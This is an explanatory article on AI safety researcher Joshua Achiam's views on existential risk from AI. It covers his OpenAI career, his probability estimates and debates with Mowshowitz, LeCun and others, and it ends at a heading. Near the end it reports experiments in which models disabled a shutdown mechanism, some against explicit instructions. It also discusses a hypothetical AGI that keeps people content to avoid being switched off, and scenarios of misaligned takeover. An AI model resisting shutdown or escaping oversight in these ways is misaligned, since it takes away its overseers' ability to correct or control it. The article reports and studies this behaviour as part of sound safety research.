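# Joshua Achiam on why AI risk should be neither dismissed nor treated as certain doom

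## Who is Joshua Achiam, and what dispute is he part of?

Joshua Achiam is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2017 until July 2026. He started as an intern, led the mission alignment team from September 2024, and was chief futurist in his last months there. He has also argued publicly about the dangers of AI for years, mostly in short posts on Twitter, both with people who see no serious danger in advanced AI and with people who expect it to kill everyone. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of his posts from 2021 to 2024, with dates, in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024).

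The debate is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary, but it roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. At an online event that OpenAI (2026) hosted in February 2026, Achiam used the definition in the company's charter, which is a system able to do most of the economically valuable work that people do today. A reader who asked him questions in the comments on Mowshowitz's collection used a more demanding definition, AI that could make the top human experts obsolete in most non-physical tasks. Two people can therefore disagree about when AGI will arrive even if they expect much the same technology.

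An existential risk ("x-risk" in most of the posts) is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A badly misaligned AGI could cause an existential catastrophe, but so could people using an AI that does exactly what they ask.

A hard take-off is a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Much of the disagreement over risk is about whether to expect one. If AI improves over years, developers can watch weaker systems fail and fix the faults before building stronger systems. If the jump takes days, the first serious failure could come from a system that nobody can stop.

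### Career

Achiam told the audience at the February 2026 event that he had first wanted to work on faster-than-light space travel. He took degrees in physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida, then decided that artificial intelligence might help people solve such problems and went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a doctorate. There he worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. The mistakes a program makes while learning this way are a problem if it controls a robot or a vehicle. According to a report in the Chinese business daily Yicai, *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), his research under the Berkeley professor Pieter Abbeel dealt with safe exploration, which is the study of how a system can learn by trial and error while keeping harmful actions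 within limits.

Achiam joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and became a full-time employee that December. Besides safety research, he worked on Spinning Up in Deep RL, a set of teaching materials on reinforcement learning. He said at the OpenAI event that he first concentrated on technical safety methods, but later came to think that some safety questions have no technical answer, because people have to negotiate how much risk they will accept.

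Achiam went on to lead OpenAI's mission alignment team, whose name has caused some confusion. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, whereas alignment research is the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced Achiam's appointment on September 25, 2024, the same day that Mira Murati, the chief technical officer, said she was leaving. Achiam describes the work as covering international security, ways for charities to use AI, and new kinds of risk that existing safety frameworks might miss.

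In February 2026 OpenAI broke up the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company. 吕 reported that, according to the company, they were still doing similar work. In the same article, 吕 called Achiam's next post nominal and wrote that it took away his power to review products before launch, but gave no source for that.

Achiam was chief futurist, a job he described in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* as "studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". He shared it with Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and the Department of Energy. One of their main subjects was the effect of letting AI systems "think" for longer on each problem, which gives an advantage to whoever owns the most computing power. In a paper on AI and international security, Achiam and his colleagues also argued that uncertainty about what AI will do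 is itself dangerous, because governments that expect very different futures can misjudge one another.

Achiam announced in early July 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. According to 吕's summary of his farewell message, he gave no specific reason and said he had thought about leaving for a long time. He wrote that the whole world now knew the "secret" of what AI could become, so it seemed possible to pursue the mission from outside a leading laboratory. He described the stakes mostly as what humanity could gain: peace, unprecedented prosperity, and wide social and scientific possibilities. He ended with a tribute to AGI safety.

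Other safety staff left OpenAI around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam with Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. The Yicai article, citing unnamed people in the industry, treats Achiam's exit as a sign that commercial pressure was crowding out safety. Nothing in its account of his message supports that, although departing employees do not always give their reasons.

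### The 2018 argument with Elon Musk

Achiam had been a full-time OpenAI employee for about two months when he clashed with Elon Musk, one of the company's founders. He described the episode under oath on May 13, 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Musk alleged that they had turned a charity into a source of private wealth.

The clash took place in February 2018, as Musk was stepping down from the board, at a meeting of about 50 or 60 people, nearly all of OpenAI's staff. Local News Matters reported Achiam's testimony that Musk told employees Tesla would speed up its own AI work and that he expected to recruit engineers who might otherwise join OpenAI. He was unhappy that OpenAI had not overtaken Google's DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that, according to the same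 testimony, Musk was also motivated by fear that another company would reach AGI first and misuse it.

Several of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk set off a race to AGI. Achiam called such a race an "unsafe proposition". He argued that it would be reckless to create AGI without first making sure it was safe, because so much about it was unknown. Musk called him a jackass. At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden donkey, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

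Achiam had a stake in the case. Under cross-examination he agreed that he had held OpenAI shares worth more than $10 million, and he also praised Altman and Brockman and called the company deeply committed to safety. Brockman gave a similar account of Musk's attitude at that meeting. eNCA's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* reports Brockman's testimony that Musk meant to develop AI at Tesla without regard for safety. The two accounts agree on the substance, but Brockman was a defendant, and both accounts come from OpenAI's side.

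Achiam's 2018 objection already included much of his later position. He thought AGI was dangerous enough that rushing to build it was reckless, yet he then spent eight more years at a company that was trying to build it. There was a similar tension on Musk's side. Earlier in the trial, his lead lawyer, Steven Molo, wanted the jury to hear an expert witness on the danger of human extinction, which Molo called "a real risk". OpenAI objected. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4* reports that the judge kept the subject out and remarked that it was ironic for Musk to be developing the same technology. You can't reliably tell what someone believes about AI risk from whether they build AI or warn about it.

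### From "nothing to worry about" to near-certain extinction

People at one end of the range think that AGI is far off, or that its severe risks need no serious attention. In his posts, Achiam usually treats Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, as the representative of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky is at the other end. He has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s and expects that an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. Achiam calls people near this end "doomers".

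Most specialists fall somewhere between the two. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held what he called the traditional view, that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but he found more opposition to it than he had expected. He concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common each opinion is, but they show that people who work on AI safety do not share one forecast.

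OpenAI's official position is also in the middle. The company's *AI progress and recommendations* describes the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and the possible benefits as enormous. Mowshowitz is closer to Yudkowsky. He expects the default course to end badly, so he thinks good outcomes are possible only if people deliberately engineer them.

Placing views on AI risk on a single scale from calm to alarm leaves out a good deal. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, criticise another popular two-sided picture, in which an "ethics" camp worries about AI's present harms and an "alignment" camp worries about future systems. They call this a false binary and set out where the two groups differ and where they agree. The same caution applies to arguments about extinction. People can differ over how likely a catastrophe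 is, how fast it would come, what would cause it and what to do about it, and answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Achiam doesn't fully agree with either side. In April 2023 he wrote that a hard take-off was extremely unlikely, which separates him from Yudkowsky. In the same remarks he wrote that existential risk was real and that AGI would make several kinds of it more likely. In March 2021 he had written "I consider myself one of the x-risk people", adding that most of them would reject his ideas about prevention. He wanted AI developers to adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions, such as identifying hazards and ranking them in a form that others can check. In March 2024 he objected to both "total doomerism" and "unconcerned optimism" in a single post.

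### How Mowshowitz misread him

In the autumn of 2024, shortly after Achiam's promotion, Mowshowitz wrote about some of Achiam's older comments. He mistook Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, for its head of alignment. He also wrongly presented him as lecturing effective altruists that the risk from misaligned AGI was not real. (Effective altruists try to find the ways of doing the most good, and many of them regard AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity.) Together, the two mistakes gave the alarming impression that OpenAI had put its technical alignment work under someone who denied the problem. Other people repeated the claim.

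A week later Mowshowitz apologised for trying to reach Achiam for comment by a poor method when better ones were available, and for not searching for other statements that would have supplied the context. He then assembled the dated collection, and Achiam checked a draft to confirm it had no major errors. From this fuller record, Mowshowitz concluded that Achiam "clearly believes that misalignment risk from AGI is real".

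One of Achiam's remarks to effective altruists shows how easily readers could mistake him for someone who dismisses AI risk. He wrote that anyone who puts the chance at 5 to 10 percent or more that AGI will "immediately and intentionally kill everyone" is not thinking clearly. The remark is harsh, but it concerns only that scenario, and a person could agree with it and still fear a catastrophe that unfolds over decades or starts with an accident or a war. Achiam began by writing, "This is not to say there are no x-risks from AGI". But readers whose main worry is a sudden takeover see that worry dismissed, and can easily conclude that he dismisses the whole subject. His hostility to Yudkowsky, whom he declared in March 2023 no longer worth taking seriously, made this reading more likely.

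After the correction, one commenter on the collection still argued that the first interpretation had been entirely right. Another asked what Achiam based his estimate of near-term extinction, about one in a million, on. He might have thought that AGI would not arrive in time, that misaligned AI would do damage without taking over, or that it could take over and leave some people alive. These are very different beliefs, and the last offers little reassurance.

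Mowshowitz still disagreed with Achiam on most of the substance, and he chose the posts and wrote the commentary around them. Achiam checked the draft, which is good evidence that the collection has no serious factual errors, but this does not mean he accepted Mowshowitz's interpretations.

On November 12, 2022, less than three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, Achiam wrote that the timelines and probabilities people were claiming for AGI and existential risk were "way, way out of connection to reality". In February 2026 he told the OpenAI audience that AI was already "pretty close", by most subjective measures, to what people would historically have considered AGI. An August 2026 interview with him, Achiam and Jaffee (2026), *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*, goes further and suggests that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it.

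## What does he think is wrong with dismissing AI risk?

Achiam mainly objects that people who dismiss AI risk claim more certainty than anyone has. He shares their doubts about a hard take-off and about most predictions of doom. But he objects when someone goes from "this is unlikely" to "this can't happen, so we don't need to prepare for it".

He made the argument bit by bit, mostly in the posts that *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* preserves. He later claimed, in 2026, that AGI may already be here.

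### Why "unlikely" doesn't mean "impossible"

On April 25, 2023, Achiam criticised Yann LeCun for calling a hard take-off "utterly impossible" (Achiam's paraphrase). Achiam thought physics largely ruled one out, but he called LeCun's flat denial about the least "genre-savvy" thing a person could do. In disaster films, the expert who promises that nothing can go wrong is usually proved wrong.

The joke proves nothing, but it does illustrate why someone who calls an event impossible can never learn that they were wrong. Calling it impossible means giving it a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a belief, you multiply your starting odds by a factor that depends on the new evidence. Zero times anything is zero, so evidence can change your mind if you start at one in a thousand, but not if you start at zero.

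Treating the risk as zero also removes any reason to act on it. People often weigh a danger by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths. Even one in a million, Achiam's figure for human extinction within ten years, comes to 8,000, and governments regulate industries to prevent far fewer. Achiam didn't write out this arithmetic, but he reached the same conclusion in April 2023, when he said that existential risk was real "even if unlikely" and that people should definitely reduce it.

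In the same remarks he said that the vulnerable world hypothesis seemed true. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that some technologies, once people discover them, would devastate civilisation by default. If it is true, showing that AI will never want to harm us would rule out only some of the danger. In one of Achiam's examples, people ask a helpful, aligned AGI to solve a scientific problem, and the solution lets someone build a superweapon.

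Multiplying probability by harm also has a weakness, because if any probability above zero were enough, anybody could demand action by inventing a terrible enough story. Achiam's argument therefore also requires the risk to be large enough to take seriously. In July 2023 he called existential risk from AGI "nonnegligible", but that's a judgement he can't derive from the multiplication.

His own reason for doubting a hard take-off is also inconclusive. Antoine Buteau's notes on the August 2026 interview, *lessons from joshua achiam*, record Achiam's conjecture that intelligence may have a ceiling, because a given amount of energy and space can support only so much computation. According to the notes, he said he couldn't yet estimate how far away that ceiling was. It could be far above human ability, and a ceiling doesn't determine how quickly AI would reach it.

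### Arguing about likelihoods

On June 7, 2023, Achiam wrote that it made little sense to collect "arguments for" and "arguments against" existential risk. He said people should instead discuss how likely particular scenarios were, because they didn't know what would happen. This criticism applies to people who dismiss the risk as well as to those who are certain of doom.

A recent debate shows how much this can change a disagreement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They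 would have been on opposite sides if they had argued over whether the explosion "will happen", but once they gave probabilities, they agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that civilisation needed a plan either way.

Mowshowitz objects that Achiam's method tends to favour optimism. Suppose someone lists five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 1 percent chance. They may conclude that there is about a 95 percent chance things will turn out fine. But that 95 percent includes every disaster they failed to think of, so Mowshowitz won't assume that the remaining probability all belongs to good outcomes. A careful forecaster can set aside some probability for unlisted disasters, though the two sides would then disagree about how much.

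By March 23, 2024, Achiam thought the discussion had swung too far towards "everything is fine". He called unconcerned optimism "jarring and indefensible", and said that optimism based on "LeCun said so" was worse. Yann LeCun's expertise can't settle the dispute, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with him, both consider AI a serious threat to humanity.

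The split among experts makes outright dismissal hard to justify. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) considers the view that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become superintelligent and transform the world shortly afterwards. He points out that each claim describes both a direction of change and its speed and scale. He argues that it would be wrong to dismiss the view as the work of charlatans, partly because AI pioneers and people with good forecasting records take it seriously. You can accept the direction and still doubt the speed, as Achiam roughly did in 2023.

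Achiam also objected when critics attacked the motives of people worried about AI. In one undated thread, he defended effective altruists against the charge that they had played down their interest in extinction from AI while pretending to care about other causes. He criticized Yudkowsky in the same thread, and elsewhere he told effective altruists not to seek power because their movement was too dysfunctional. But he thought the accusation about their motives was false, and even if it were true, it wouldn't make AI any safer.

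### Has AGI already arrived?

People can also dismiss the danger by saying that AGI is too far off to worry about. Achiam had some sympathy with this view in November 2022, when he rejected the timelines then circulating. Even then, he said AGI could plausibly have catastrophic effects. By 2026 he had moved much closer to the people whose timelines he had criticised.

In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the recording of its February event, he discussed three reasons people give for saying AGI isn't here yet. One is that AI still does worse than people at a long list of tasks. He expected further research to gradually shorten the list.

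Another is that AI can't work alone for long. Against this, he cited the evaluation group METR, which estimates how long a task each new model can complete about half the time. Achiam said the length was roughly five to ten hours for leading models and had been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, you could predict fairly well when AI would handle much longer jobs. However, employers expect workers to succeed far more than half the time.

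The remaining gap is continual learning, the ability to learn from a small amount of experience. Achiam noted that even GPT-3, a 2020 model, could learn some things from examples in its prompt, and he expected this ability to grow. He was less sure about this and told the audience to ask OpenAI's researchers. He thought that within a couple of years people would look back and agree that AI had crossed the threshold, perhaps without being able to say when.

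In an interview he and Jaffee published on August 4, 2026, Achiam explained how society could already have crossed the threshold without noticing. He thinks most people have adapted to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years ago, and that the biggest changes may arrive gradually.

Someone who compares each model only with the one before it sees modest improvements and can miss how much has changed overall. Achiam's own comparisons cover about a decade. In February he recalled that AI conversation systems produced near-gibberish in 2015, whereas by 2025 AI was solving hard research problems. According to the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, he wrote in his July 8 farewell message that computers could neither speak nor think when he joined OpenAI in 2017.

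If he is right about this, the feeling that AGI hasn't arrived is weak evidence. But people would also feel that way if it hadn't arrived, so the claim needs evidence about what AI can do.

Exam scores are weak evidence that AI can do a professional's job. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to turn into a benchmark, the less it resembles professional work. Their example is GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the bar exam. The exam tests knowledge of the law, which language models recall well, but much of a lawyer's work calls for judgement and has no single correct answer.

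Part of this objection doesn't apply to the Remote Labor Index, because it uses real paid freelance projects. Evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a human professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

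In thirteen months, AI went from matching professionals on one project in forty to matching them on about two in five. That is strong evidence against the belief that AI that can do skilled work is still far off. It also makes it harder to argue that progress on benchmarks has no connection with paid work.

Fable 5.2 fell short on almost 59 percent of the projects, so even for this one kind of work it doesn't yet meet the "most" in OpenAI's charter definition of AGI. The index also leaves out physical jobs, and a freelance project is more self-contained than running a department. Under the charter's definition, the index doesn't support the claim that AGI has already arrived. It might under a looser definition, but then the claim depends heavily on the choice of definition.

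A failed project can still come close to succeeding, so the score doesn't measure how far AI has left to go. But at that score, a client would have to check every result to find the good ones. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers a reader who uses AI every day at work and sees nothing like the progress that enthusiasts describe. Patel agrees that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, so he evidently thinks researchers can fix the problem soon.

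### The best case for less alarm

LeCun's case is stronger than the word "impossible" suggests. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Animals evolved that drive because it helped them survive and reproduce. AI has no such history, so greater intelligence alone wouldn't make it want to dominate. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that an intelligent machine must want power, but it doesn't address Achiam's superweapon example, in which people supply the bad intentions.

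The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar distinction between intelligence and goals in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He added that many doom stories contradict themselves, because they imagine engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) discusses the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligent AI appears to be aligned, brings cures and prosperity, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has estimated a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

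Pinker is right to be suspicious of such a detailed story, since every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. But showing that one scenario is improbable doesn't make the others improbable. In his point about foolish engineers, Pinker also assumes that caution will outweigh commercial pressure. Achiam had written on April 28, 2023, that the market "explicitly wants" to give AI power, because companies gain by letting it make complex decisions with little or no human oversight.

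Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case, and it holds even if AI keeps improving quickly. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning those methods into products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. A sudden advance in methods doesn't produce a sudden change in how people work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

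Mistakes slow adoption further where they can do serious harm. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, by which point the doctor already suspected an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this, and the rules that follow them, to keep adoption slow in high-stakes work.

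They also expect the threshold for AGI to keep moving, because when machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and people shift to work that machines can't yet do. An AI could eventually complete every project in today's Remote Labor Index while people earned their living from other work. On this view, an AGI that nobody notices is much less alarming than it sounds, because it would still take decades to change society.

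Achiam agrees with part of this. He said in February 2026 that changes in society were lagging well behind the technology but were still happening fast. The industrial revolution took centuries and the internet took decades, which gave people time to set new standards for problems such as pollution. He doubted that people would have as long to adapt to AI. In his undated essay *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, he mostly expects many AI systems to develop over time without abrupt jumps, but he warns that people could easily make decisions about using them that cause great harm or deprive humanity of much of what it might have gained.

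Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to estimate probabilities. You can't learn much from a median about rare disasters, which Achiam thinks the dismissers neglect. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to make society more resilient to catastrophe, but they warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A small chance of disaster can't justify every precaution, because some precautions are dangerous themselves. This is a stronger objection to a ban on advanced AI than to the ordinary engineering practices that Achiam recommended in 2021, which would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

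## Why does he take the risk seriously but reject doom?

Achiam thinks AI could lead to human extinction, but he considers some routes far more plausible than others. He is most dismissive of the scenario that most worries Yudkowsky, in which an AI decides to kill everyone. He takes accidents, misuse by people and slow changes in humanity itself more seriously.

### His estimates

Achiam put the chance that everyone will be dead within ten years at one in a million, and within a hundred years at "much less than 100%". *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* does not date the post, but Mowshowitz takes the ten years to end in 2032, so Achiam probably wrote it in 2022.

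If the danger stayed the same every year, a one-in-a-million risk over a decade would come to about one in 100,000 over a century. Hardly anyone would describe that as "much less than 100%", so Achiam presumably expected most of the danger to come later. The phrase could mean 1 percent or 40 percent. It doesn't even rule out Mowshowitz's own estimate, as Mowshowitz notes, and he suspects that Achiam was just tired of people who say 99 percent.

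Achiam said, probably in November 2022, that people who put the chance of immediate, intentional killing by AGI at 5 to 10 percent or more aren't thinking clearly. Mowshowitz calls the remark overconfident, partly because people mean different things by AGI and may not be picturing the same system as Achiam.

In a thread on November 12, 2022, he described himself as a half-insider among the effective altruists and Yudkowsky's readers. He thought that anxiety and wild speculation had inflated this group's estimates of the chance of extinction within ten years, and that its members punished anyone who objected. He wrote that outsiders could tell something was wrong and so discounted everyone who worked on AI safety.

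The AI researcher David Krueger (2022) replied the next day that many people in the field underappreciated Achiam's points, but that he had "several significant disagreements". His reply was friendlier than Achiam had led readers to expect, though it's only one response. Even if Achiam was right about the culture, the danger could still be as serious as anxious people think.

### Killing, accidents, misuse and gradual change

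In the same thread, Achiam called it "egregiously silly" to think that an AGI would find murder useful. He argued that an AGI that wanted to control its surroundings and avoid being switched off could make people so happy that they would want to help it. He expected this peaceful route to be more likely, comparing it to the way physical systems tend to settle into low-energy states. He also thought that pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast amount of human writing, would tilt AGI towards human values. He acknowledged that he probably still needed to write a post about deception.

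This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI could stay in control only by killing people. It doesn't show that pleasing people would be easier than killing them, which would depend on what the AI could do and how much trouble people could cause it. The peaceful route isn't obviously safe either. If an AI kept everyone contented so that they never took back control, humanity could permanently lose its say over its future, and many people would call that an existential catastrophe.

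Achiam thought the AI safety community underrated accidents. His example was an AGI so helpful that it assists with something very dangerous because neither it nor the people asking can see the danger. He said that even a well-aligned AI can't notice the danger and warn them if people have divided up the information so that it sees only part of the project. The superweapon example is similar, except that somebody may also want the weapon. Mowshowitz agrees that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without intending one. But he says he would happily accept that level of risk if people otherwise had AI under control, because he considers losing control much more dangerous.

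Achiam described "gradual transformations of humanity" as moderately plausible and complained that most discussions left them out. He wrote that some futures might look like an existential catastrophe to one person and a glorious utopia to another. Mowshowitz mostly counts such futures as wins, since people would already have solved the problem of controlling AI, and says his estimate of doom would be higher if he didn't count them that way. So two people can expect the same future and still report different probabilities of doom.

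In August 2023 Achiam wrote that *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI, was the only AI film to predict the future correctly. In his reading, fairly ordinary safety methods work well enough to prevent doom, but the AIs come to want a life of their own and drift away from people. One reader replied by citing the economist Robin Hanson, who compared the film to a story in which schoolchildren can buy atom bombs at the corner shop and life otherwise goes on as normal. Mowshowitz similarly objected that the people in *Her* survive because the writer needed them for a story about people, so their survival is no evidence about what AI would do.

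### Which step does he doubt?

The reader who asked about the basis for the one-in-a-million figure thought a takeover would probably leave some people alive but could easily kill billions. He suggested asking instead about the chance of a violent takeover if AGI arrives by 2032.

The chance of extinction by this route is the product of three chances: that AGI arrives by 2032, that a misaligned AI then takes over, and that nobody survives. Suppose Achiam gave AGI a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2032 and, if it did, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a takeover by that date. To get to one in a million, he would have to put the chance of nobody surviving the takeover at one in a hundred. Those numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the estimate could be so low mostly because he expected some people to survive. In that case, we could infer little from it about the risk of billions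 of deaths.

Achiam didn't think AGI was very far away, so doubts about its arrival can't explain much of the figure. In the November 2022 thread he expected AGI within two decades, "with things getting weird soon", and his best guess was about another ten years. He expected bottlenecks to delay superintelligence in many fields, so AI would certainly not reach it in the first week of improving itself, but the bottlenecks wouldn't necessarily take decades to overcome.

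In 2026 he said that AGI was close, or perhaps already here, which is roughly six years earlier than his best guess in 2022. His timeline has therefore shortened, but he hasn't reversed his view. If he had started with a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2032 and now treats it as nearly certain, his estimate of the chance of extinction should be about ten times higher, unless he has become more optimistic about one of the other steps.

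### What if his model is wrong?

Mowshowitz's main objection to Achiam's one-in-a-million figure is that Achiam could have misunderstood how AI works. If there is a 1 percent chance that his understanding of AI is badly wrong, and a 1 percent chance that everyone dies within ten years if it is, the risk from that possibility alone is one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times Achiam's figure, without counting any risk if he is right. With the same 1 percent chance of everyone dying if he is wrong, he would have to be at least 99.99 percent sure of his understanding to bring the risk down to one in a million.

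Achiam could answer that even if he is wrong, the risk is below 1 percent, because the estimate covers only the literal death of everyone by about 2032. Mowshowitz accepts that this makes the number "less crazy", but he would worry more about the chance that by then the world is on a path that makes extinction inevitable. Still, if Achiam is wrong, Yudkowsky may be right, and Yudkowsky expects a risk well above 1 percent, so the objection to the one-in-a-million estimate succeeds.

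One in ten thousand is still 500 times lower than 5 percent, so this calculation doesn't justify the estimates that Achiam ridiculed, but other inputs could. Someone who gives Yudkowsky's view a 10 percent chance of being right, and thinks that if it is, AGI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone at once, ends up at 5 percent. They may be giving Yudkowsky too much credit, but they are thinking clearly.

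### "Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety"

Achiam's low estimates go with a broader view of how history unfolds, which he set out in an essay he linked to in the November 2022 thread. In it, he compares two ways of thinking about AGI to two branches of physics.

On what he calls View 1, AGI works like a chaotic system. A tiny difference in the weather today can lead to completely different weather weeks later. If the arrival of AGI is like that, what people do during a short period now will decide everything that follows, including whether they save or lose all future life and joy.

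View 2 resembles statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles. A gas's pressure is easy to predict even though the path of each molecule isn't, because the individual movements average out. Similarly, on this view, developers would gradually build many increasingly advanced AI systems, and sudden jumps would make little difference in the long run. The worst outcomes would be improbable. If enough scientists came to care about safety and ethics, things would most likely go well.

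Achiam put himself at "something like 10% View 1 and 90% View 2". He doubted that anything people do today will much affect the AI of a civilisation that can use the energy of a whole galaxy.

The essay's warning about lasting harm from bad choices is in tension with View 2. If individual choices average out, it's hard to see how a few bad ones could permanently limit humanity's prospects. The averaging also works only when the errors are independent. A gas has a steady pressure because its molecules move largely independently, but thousands of companies might use the same few AI models and make the same mistake at once. Achiam raised this danger in the November 2022 thread, where he said he was "definitely worried" that AI would run many things in ways people can't explain, which would create "correlated risk".

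A 10 percent weight on View 1 is a strong reason to be careful, because under that view everything depends on what people do now. That weight isn't a 10 percent chance of doom, since View 1 also allows for a wonderful outcome.

By July 2026 he sounded closer to View 1. According to The Paper, he wrote in his farewell message that humanity's future depends on every choice people make together about AGI and superintelligence, and that everything hangs by a thread but, more importantly, anything is possible. This is very different from saying that today's efforts are mostly statistical noise. But people write farewell messages to inspire their colleagues, so it may not be a considered change of mind.

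### Does every goal lead to power-seeking?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead an AI to the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An AI trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both fail if someone switched them off. The claim is central to Yudkowsky's case because it means an AI could become dangerous without anyone giving it a violent goal.

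On March 9, 2023, Achiam objected that people worried about extinction treat this as needing no proof. He pointed out that you can restate any goal "make X true" as "make X true by means of Y", where Y is a particular series of actions. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to stop you from switching it off. But if its goal is to deliver coffee by walking to the kitchen, filling a cup and walking back, then fighting you isn't one of the steps, and the robot would fail at its goal if it did so.

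There are vastly more of these detailed goals. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, a single goal of the first kind turns into 10<sup>20</sup> goals of the second kind. Achiam asked what would follow if the goals that lead to power-seeking had "measure zero" among all possible goals, meaning that a random draw has zero probability of picking one, even though it could. For example, if you pick a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability of getting exactly one half is zero. If power-seeking goals were that rare, Achiam wrote, a slightly misaligned AI would almost surely be harmless.

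Mowshowitz called it absurd to think that such goals have measure zero. People spend much of their lives on subgoals they don't care about for their own sake, and he expects the same of any AI with a big ambition. But Achiam had raised that possibility only as a hypothetical, and his main claim was that nobody knows how common the dangerous goals are.

Whether a set has measure zero depends on how you sample. Suppose you pick a number between 0 and 1 by tossing a coin and writing down one half whenever it lands heads. One half then comes up at least 50 percent of the time, even though it is only one of infinitely many numbers in that range. Similarly, you can't learn which goals an AI will have by counting the possible ones, because training doesn't sample them evenly.

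Developers often reward a model for its results, such as code that passes a set of tests. They usually can't list the correct steps in advance, and would have much less need for the AI if they could. Rewarding results favours broad goals, which leave the means open. But developers also train models to avoid certain behaviour, and human writing is full of rules about acceptable means. Achiam was right that people need to investigate which goals training produces. However, the enormous number of harmless goals isn't reassuring if training rarely produces them.

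Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish have since tested how models respond when a shutdown would stop them from finishing a task. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on, in some cases even though they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The goal of finishing the problems seems to have been enough to cause this, though nobody had given the models a grander one.

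Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) examined the same kind of test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped interfering once its instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. This fits Achiam's argument quite well, since a clear limit on how the model could pursue its task removed the dangerous subgoal. But somebody had to think of the limit and state it clearly, and other models had ignored an explicit instruction. The experiments make it hard to believe that such subgoals almost never appear, but they don't show that the subgoals are inevitable or that a model would kill to achieve them.

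### Would AIs have to compete for resources?

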